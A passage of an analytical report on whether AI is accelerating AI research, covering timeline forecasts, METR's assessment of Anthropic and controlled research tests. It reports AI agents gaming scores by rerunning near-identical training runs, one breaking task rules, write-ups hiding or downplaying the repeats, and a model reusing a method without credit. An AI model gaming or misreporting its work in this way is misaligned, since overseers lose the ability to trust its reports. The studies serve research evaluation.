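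The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced these calculations at the end of 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. Forecasts then moved earlier. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

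*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the part above 1. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and assumed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

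The starting values are uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for the current uplift, based on a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's staff had reported about 4. If the part of the uplift above 1 doubled every 3.6 months, as the staff surveys suggest, the automated coder would arrive about half a year earlier.

The AI Futures Project also modelled the speed of the feedback loop more realistically. Its earlier model applied software improvements immediately, while the new one includes the training run needed to put them into an AI system. This lowers the chance of a very fast take-off, for the reason Ord gives in his work on generation times.

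The forecasts moved sharply in November, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

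The 1.7 covers progress from computing power as well as software, so it is not a progress multiplier. If half of progress normally comes from computing power, and AI does not affect that half, software has to improve about 2.4 times as fast to give 1.7 overall. That is still less than half the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder.

Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations for the superhuman researcher range from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match the speed-up of 1.7. The date is later if the simulations must also match the speed-up of only 1.2 in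 May 2026, because growth was then slower than in most of those simulations.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems. The filtered model depends directly on METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration, but METR would not be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. Several extrapolations use figures from Anthropic or its staff. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave almost the same date for the automated coder, and he became slightly more confident. But one new report moved the forecasts three months later.

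In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the same report and calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this extrapolation naive. Whether it compounds depends on the returns ratio and on how far AI's help with coding extends to the rest of research.

### How AI 2027 has done

The scenario is unusually easy to score because it gives many figures for specific dates. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70 to 90%.

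AI's contribution to research scored far worse than the other measures. The AI Futures Project says its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI slowed programmers down. The group thinks uplift reached the estimated level only in late 2025. By November 2026, however, it judged the same quantity to be ahead of schedule. The progress multiplier is central to the scenario, but it is one of the hardest quantities to check, and its score can change completely when a better measurement appears.

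In 2025, outside forecasters at FutureSearch adapted the scenario's models and expected slower progress, citing research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. They thought the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher would take a year, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's four months. A year later they were more impressed, and found many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

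By contrast, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks AI 2027 greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. He compared the scenario's predictions of how long a task AI could complete 80% of the time with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found them 111 and 114 times too long. Part of this gap probably comes from comparing tidy test problems with messy projects, so it doesn't mean that AI is progressing a hundred times more slowly than in the scenario. But AI researchers do messy projects, so a forecast of how much AI speeds up their work has to allow for the difference.

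### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* defines a year of AI progress differently from AI 2027. It counts the combined effect of a year's growth in computing power and software at recent rates, which it equates with a tenfold rise in effective compute. Fitting three years of progress into one using software alone would therefore require a thousandfold gain in efficiency, and fitting in ten would require a ten-billion-fold gain.

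Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. This implies roughly a 40% chance of three to ten years of progress in less than one, and a 40% chance of a smaller or slower burst. More chips would add to the total progress.

The probabilities are based on a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with different values for its uncertain quantities. Forethought samples these values so that two ranges are equally likely if the ratio between their endpoints is the same. For example, a quantity is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, if both ranges are allowed.

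One of these quantities is how much software can improve after AI has taken over AI research. Forethought assumes that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient, which equals 6 to 16 years of progress. This is especially hard to estimate because it concerns algorithms that nobody has invented.

The limit also matters for longer benchmarks. Suppose the feedback loop uses up all the possible gains in software within a decade, while training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The growth in compute adds about seven years of progress over the decade, for a total of 13 to 23 years. That is an average speed-up of only 1.3 to 2.3 times, even if ten years of progress arrived in the first twelve months. On these assumptions, a century of AI progress in a decade is impossible unless computing power grows much faster than fivefold a year.

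A century of technological progress in a decade might still be possible. AI software a million times more efficient could supply far more research effort than Forethought's century equation requires, as long as experiments and equipment do not limit it. So forecasts of years of AI progress cannot simply be converted into years of technological progress.

### Asking forecasters

Fewer studies have asked a panel directly about acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes the possibility that many years of progress at the current rate could fit into months. For this pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

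The participants estimated the chance of a rapid acceleration from automated AI research, and of large effects on society, if AI systems achieved various hypothetical test results. These conditional estimates separate disagreement about whether AI will achieve a result from disagreement about what would follow. Two forecasters could give the same overall probability of acceleration even if one doubts that AI will ever pass a demanding research test and the other expects it to pass but thinks that experiments would still hold back progress.

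A conditional forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true, and here the outcome is also hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. A company could ban AI from half its research teams for a year, but no company in a close race has much reason to. With groups of eight and ten, a few unusual answers could also change the result.

A forecast based on published data would be easier to resolve. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three years of progress is 42 points. A panel could estimate the chance that the best score will rise by at least 42 points within some twelve-month period before 2031. The result would show whether progress on the index had tripled its pace, but not whether AI caused the speedup. To determine the cause, independent judges would need access to the companies' records, and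 the panel would have to agree in advance on how to treat extra chips and changes to the index.

Intermediate predictions help too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI precisely enough that events could prove it wrong. It also describes what would need to happen along the way, and concludes that the forecast is unlikely to come true. Epoch AI has helped analyse an AI Digest survey in which people predict AI progress over a single year, so organisers can score their answers soon afterwards.

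### The track record so far

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own and others from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI, with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred.

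| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
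| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These five misses are closer to one large error with many consequences than to five separate errors. Todd traces many of his own to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also gave too little weight to small early gains. On an exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

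The longest-range forecast that Todd scores was wrong by decades. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But a forecast for 2054 can be scored this early only if it underestimated progress, because nobody will know for decades whether one was far too optimistic. An early scorecard of long-range forecasts will therefore always contain too many that underestimated progress.

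The economy is an exception to the general pattern. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This matters for forecasts of a century of technological progress in a decade, because such progress is usually measured by total factor productivity (TFP), an economic statistic. Forecasters who underestimated AI's scores in mathematics may not be underestimating TFP growth.

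Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen within six months typically took six to 18 months. That error could be treated as a delay of up to a year or as a factor of up to three, a distinction that matters little over a few months but a great deal over a decade. If a leader predicts a century of progress in ten years and it arrives a year late, the average speed-up is still about nine times. If it takes three times as long, the average speed-up is only 3.3 times.

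## Controlled tests: can AI do the research that would drive the loop?

Forecasts of a feedback loop assume that AI can do research, and researchers use controlled tests to check this on a small scale. They set a task, limit the time and computing power, and compare AI's results with people's. These tests can show whether AI comes up with new ideas, does the engineering needed to try them, and judges which results matter. Researchers can't use them to measure how much faster a whole company would work, because that depends on how much its slowest steps hold back the rest.

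### Inventing a training method

The most direct test of whether models can produce new ideas is Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which they try to match a recent human invention that they have never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to improve on a strong older method, with 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

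On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from breaking the rules. Without that part, and with scores compared after similar training times, the figure falls to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. The transcripts show that both identified this as misleading. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person has to check everything such an AI researcher reports, so it adds less research effort than its output suggests.

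While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. So the models struggled to implement a good idea as well as to find one.

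The comparison is harsher on the models than it looks, because SDPO is a published success and the human projects that failed aren't counted. Suppose a human team with the same chips would find something as good in one attempt out of 20. Two AI runs with the same odds would both fail 90% of the time, but 50 runs would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Because developers can run many copies of a model, even a low success rate could be useful. However, neither model produced a useful new idea, so these two runs don't look like unlucky near misses.

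Other tests had similar results. The AI company Prime Intellect also ran agents without internet access. Models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference. They also gave them low marks for novelty.

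### Open-ended questions

Epoch AI's task had a score to improve, but in much research people first have to work out what a good answer would look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on this kind of work, using two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and extra chip time. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed its work.

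The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

The second project went wrong when the agent dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours, mostly after tests on artificial data. It then argued that no such detector could exist, although it had 110 hours left. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

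Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its budget in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset, but again its experiments were too small and its paper contained nothing new. The team did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That limit may also partly explain Fable 5's poor result in Epoch AI's test.

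Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the core team think runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. The test also had no human control group, and a good researcher might fail to answer such a question in six days too. But more time would probably not have helped these agents, because both gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours.

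### Targets that a computer can score

AI does much better when a computer can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults.

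The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, that is roughly $130 of model use, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues stress. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. Choosing the best of many attempts also favors methods that scored well by luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of one point, the winner would on average look about 2.6 points better than it was. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a test that the agents never saw, so the improvements were not just luck.

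The agents won more by searching than by being original. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. Runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as runs that didn't, with 30 runs in each group.

This is encouraging for a software feedback loop wherever progress can be clearly scored, as it can in work to make training cheaper. But the search depends on experiments that take little time and compute. A company can easily do 150 half-hour training runs on one chip, which take 75 hours of chip time, but it can't try 150 versions of a training run that lasts three months.

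AI can also cheat to raise a clear score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of those cases, the AI resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, much as the models did in Epoch AI's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents tended to drop exciting claims and report negative results, perhaps because they had no single number to raise.

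### Judging research

Choosing the right experiment matters a great deal when each one takes months. For their highest progress multipliers, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI will be far better at this than the best human researchers.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*, where models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

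Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The sample is too small to conclude that models' judgement has got worse, but the results show no sign of the rapid improvement that the same models show in mathematics and programming.

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviewers mixed fatal faults with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. When one reviewing tool was more lenient than the others, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

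The agents' own reviewer never accepted either paper. If AI can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use its verdicts to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. A proper test would also need to include good papers.

### How much faster people work

AI can also speed up research by helping people, without doing whole projects itself. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on real tasks from their own projects, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

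Yet after the trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by about 20%. That would have made them 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they were only 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about half. In the essay *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant finds this result quite plausible for the tools of the time, and is now less confident in the feeling of being faster.

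METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. AI cut task time by 18% among developers from the first trial, making them about 1.2 times as fast, but by only 4% among new recruits. The confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the second, so neither result rules out zero effect.

These estimates are probably too low. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to take part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure the time they spent on each task.

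Missing tasks can distort the result as much as missing people. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times faster and has no effect on the other half. If the developer keeps the faster tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, METR will measure no speed-up.

A survey avoids this problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer it, but it again measures how fast people feel they are, which can differ from how fast they are. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% productivity gain in late 2025, according to the publisher O'Reilly, but there was no control group to check it against. METR (2026) considers surveys flawed but useful, and warns that people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities. Its own survey asks separately about speed and the value of the work. A researcher who uses AI to draw ten extra charts has worked faster, but the charts may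 be worth very little.

METR's latest design compares one AI model with another. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes models (adjusts them with further training). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

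This design lets the study include people who won't work without AI, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The speed-up also depends on when the slower group stopped improving. If people with Opus 4.6 had nearly reached their final result after five hours, Fable 5 would have saved them little more than half an hour. AI also does best at tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up a script, so the same model might help much less with choosing a research question.

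METR has a similar problem when it tests models without human partners. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast gains in skills that matter for AI research, but find those skills increasingly hard to measure.

### Testing the loop itself

None of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Yet the largest, Sol, helped train the smallest, Luna, after Luna's main training run. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, and The Decoder reports that Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and assess the results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

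A score for research skill doesn't measure the strength of the feedback loop. A model could score much higher than its predecessor and still improve the next generation by less if the remaining improvements are harder to find. Luna's training doesn't show how strong the loop is either, because Luna is a smaller model than Sol, so Sol was not building a better researcher than itself.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues came closer to a real loop by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's score for good behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This improvement in behaviour doesn't necessarily make the model better at research.

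Kirgis and colleagues tried a small feedback loop by asking Fable 5 to improve the software that ran their research agents. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the main problems. They also list the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and are kept if they do better on programming tests. That loop is only partial because some of the search process never changes.

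A direct test would measure whether an improved AI system is better at making the next improvement. An original system would first spend a fixed amount of time and chips looking for more efficient ways to train models. Researchers would use what it found to train a successor with the same compute as the original. Both systems would then separately look for further improvements, starting from the new methods and with the same budget as before. The results might look like this:

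| System doing the research | Starting point | Further gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Old methods | 20% |
| Original | New methods | 12% |
| Successor | New methods | 18% |

In this made-up example, the successor is the better researcher, because it gains 18% where the original gains 12%. But the easy improvements have already been made, so progress still slows from 20% in the first round to 18% in the second. If later rounds followed the same pattern, the gains would keep shrinking. For acceleration to sustain itself, the successor would have to gain more than 20%, and each later successor would have to gain more than the one before.

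Without the middle row, researchers couldn't tell whether a smaller gain meant that the successor was a poor researcher or that ideas had become harder to find. They would also have to measure the gains on tests hidden from the AI and repeat each round many times, since luck could easily account for a difference of two percentage points.

Using small models would make the experiment affordable, but the results could be misleading because some innovations pay off mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. A loop that fades in small models might therefore keep going in large ones, though each large successor could take months to train.

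## Observation inside AI companies: has progress doubled its speed?

Controlled tests measure AI on one task at a time. Only AI companies' internal records can show whether their models as a whole are improving faster than before. Some of these companies have said in advance how much acceleration would alarm them.

The most detailed definition is in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also count "dramatic acceleration", which requires overall capabilities to be improving, or look set to improve, at twice the baseline rate. Automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

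Progress has to be twice as fast as two baselines. The first is the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI, and the second is the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

### A moving baseline

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. The original wording, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, applied to the effective compute of the world's most capable model. In March 2025, Anthropic separated this threshold from a lower one, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still defined dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of growth, at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024, into one year. Anthropic put that average at roughly 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant growth of about 1,000-fold in a year.

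By April 2026, Anthropic had dropped the fixed period and compared progress only with the rate it would expect without AI. In its example, that rate was ninefold growth a year, so doubling the speed of progress would mean 81-fold growth a year. Against the old baseline of 35-fold, 81-fold growth would be only about 1.2 times the normal pace.

Anthropic added the second part of the baseline in July. It had considered a case in which overall progress stayed constant or slowed down, but would have been far slower without AI. It decided that this should not count, because the trend might well continue instead of speeding up. The next table illustrates the difference with made-up figures, in points per year on a capability index, assuming the other conditions hold.

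| Situation | Fastest earlier pace without AI | Pace expected now without AI | Actual pace | April 2026 rule | July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up steady progress | 10 | 10 | 20 | Crossed | Crossed |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 10 | 5 | 10 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| More chips also speed up progress | 10 | 15 | 20 | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The July rule is better at detecting an explosion but worse at detecting dependence on AI. A company in the second row relies on AI for half its progress. If a shortage of chips caused its slowdown, progress could jump as soon as new data centres opened.

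The factor of two is a judgement about when to raise the alarm. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but admits that this has been hard to define. It originally worried that AI could advance faster than people could evaluate it. Doubling the pace halves the time available to test each generation of models and prepare safeguards.

A feedback loop with only half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration can also double the pace of progress, so a doubling alone doesn't prove that the loop is a runaway one. This is why the further condition about the trend matters. If Anthropic crossed the threshold and then published a heavily redacted risk report, it would have to give an outside reviewer a version with few or no redactions. It would not have to stop development, which it promises to delay only in certain circumstances,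 such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework also gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as its example of a substantial acceleration. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a much more demanding top threshold. A generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, would have to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace would have to last for several months. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

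The baseline used to measure a speedup can matter more than the multiple required. On Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), 28 points a year would be twice the pace since reasoning models appeared, but 4.7 times the pace of models without reasoning.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most information about how AI companies use their own models comes from the companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that this makes an outside investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), unusually important.

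METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working on its estimate from mid-August to late October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

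The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval allows for random variation under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 times, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times, nearly triple the earlier pace. The choice of method therefore matters more than the random variation.

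When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores would not reliably reflect Anthropic's progress. The first explanation would considerably weaken the case for a doubling.

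Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. A single jump can look like a lasting acceleration. If a company normally gains 14 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 12, progress that year is 1.9 times the normal amount, but the next year's gain may be back to 14. Mowshowitz thinks the newer internal models rule out this explanation. They raised the estimate to 1.9 from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

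According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to them. METR relied on Anthropic's records of these models' performance and did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR's team had apparently not expected this, and Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result is therefore unlikely to just reflect what the investigators already believed. But it covers tasks with clear answers, the kind on which AI does best in controlled tests, and the pace may be slower in messier work.

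### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks AI's help now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

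These conclusions are much harder to check than the AECI trend. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz adds that it also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this because the details could help rival companies move faster.

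METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose which relied on unpublished evidence. It also warns that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. For now, the 80% figure is an informed guess by people who have seen far more of the evidence than anyone else outside the company.

That percentage affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. This is a fair conclusion if current progress is compared with past progress. But Anthropic's baseline also includes a comparison with progress without AI. If 20% of the acceleration has other causes, progress without AI would now run at 1.2 times the old pace. Twice the old pace is 1.67 times that rate, so on METR's central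 figures Anthropic falls short of doubling by this comparison. If AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace, which METR would not find surprising.

AI was already helping during METR's baseline period, and correcting for this would instead raise the result. If AI had raised the average pace in that period by 10%, the 1.67 would become about 1.83. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects. Cotra quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That wording seems to fit the evidence better than a confident claim that Anthropic has or has not crossed the threshold.

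### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had been more reassuring in August, when it wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covered this statement and the company's admission that it had become less certain about the risks.

METR also read the private version, which Brinsa describes. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

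METR has the stronger argument in this dispute. Anthropic's wording accurately summarized its central estimate, but nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later AECI estimate shows how large the uncertainty is. Its central value is 1.9, but if its interval is loosely treated as a range of probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds 2.

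In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review just over 16 weeks after July 15. If progress had doubled its speed, those weeks contained over seven months of progress at the old pace.

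The August dispute followed an earlier one about Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI could do all the research. By November, this possibility was the main subject of METR's own assessment.

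### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has roughly doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works this out in three steps.

Cotra begins with effective compute. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training compute, it has to more than double the speed of algorithmic progress to double the growth rate of effective compute. She estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

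Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and can partly replace each other. If compute follows its old trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithmic progress two to three times faster therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to perhaps ten, though she calls it very uncertain. At that level, it would be as if every researcher could do ten days of work each calendar day. That would be a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people duplicate work and have to coordinate.

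The first step depends on how much algorithms normally contribute. The required speed-up in algorithmic progress is 1 plus the ratio of the gain in overall speed to the algorithms' share of normal progress. Doubling the overall speed is a gain of 1, so if the share is half, the required speed-up is 1 + 1/0.5, or 3. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the share is about 41% and the required speed-up is 3.5. If efficiency normally grows only 1.6-fold, the lowest recent estimate, the share falls to 23% and the required speed-up rises to 5.4. Cotra's range therefore depends on algorithms having a fairly large share of normal progress.

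The second step is even more sensitive. Cotra assumes that labour has a weight of one half. The next table, a separate calculation, shows the labour uplift needed at other weights.

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour has a weight of 0.7 | Labour has a weight of 0.5 | Labour has a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
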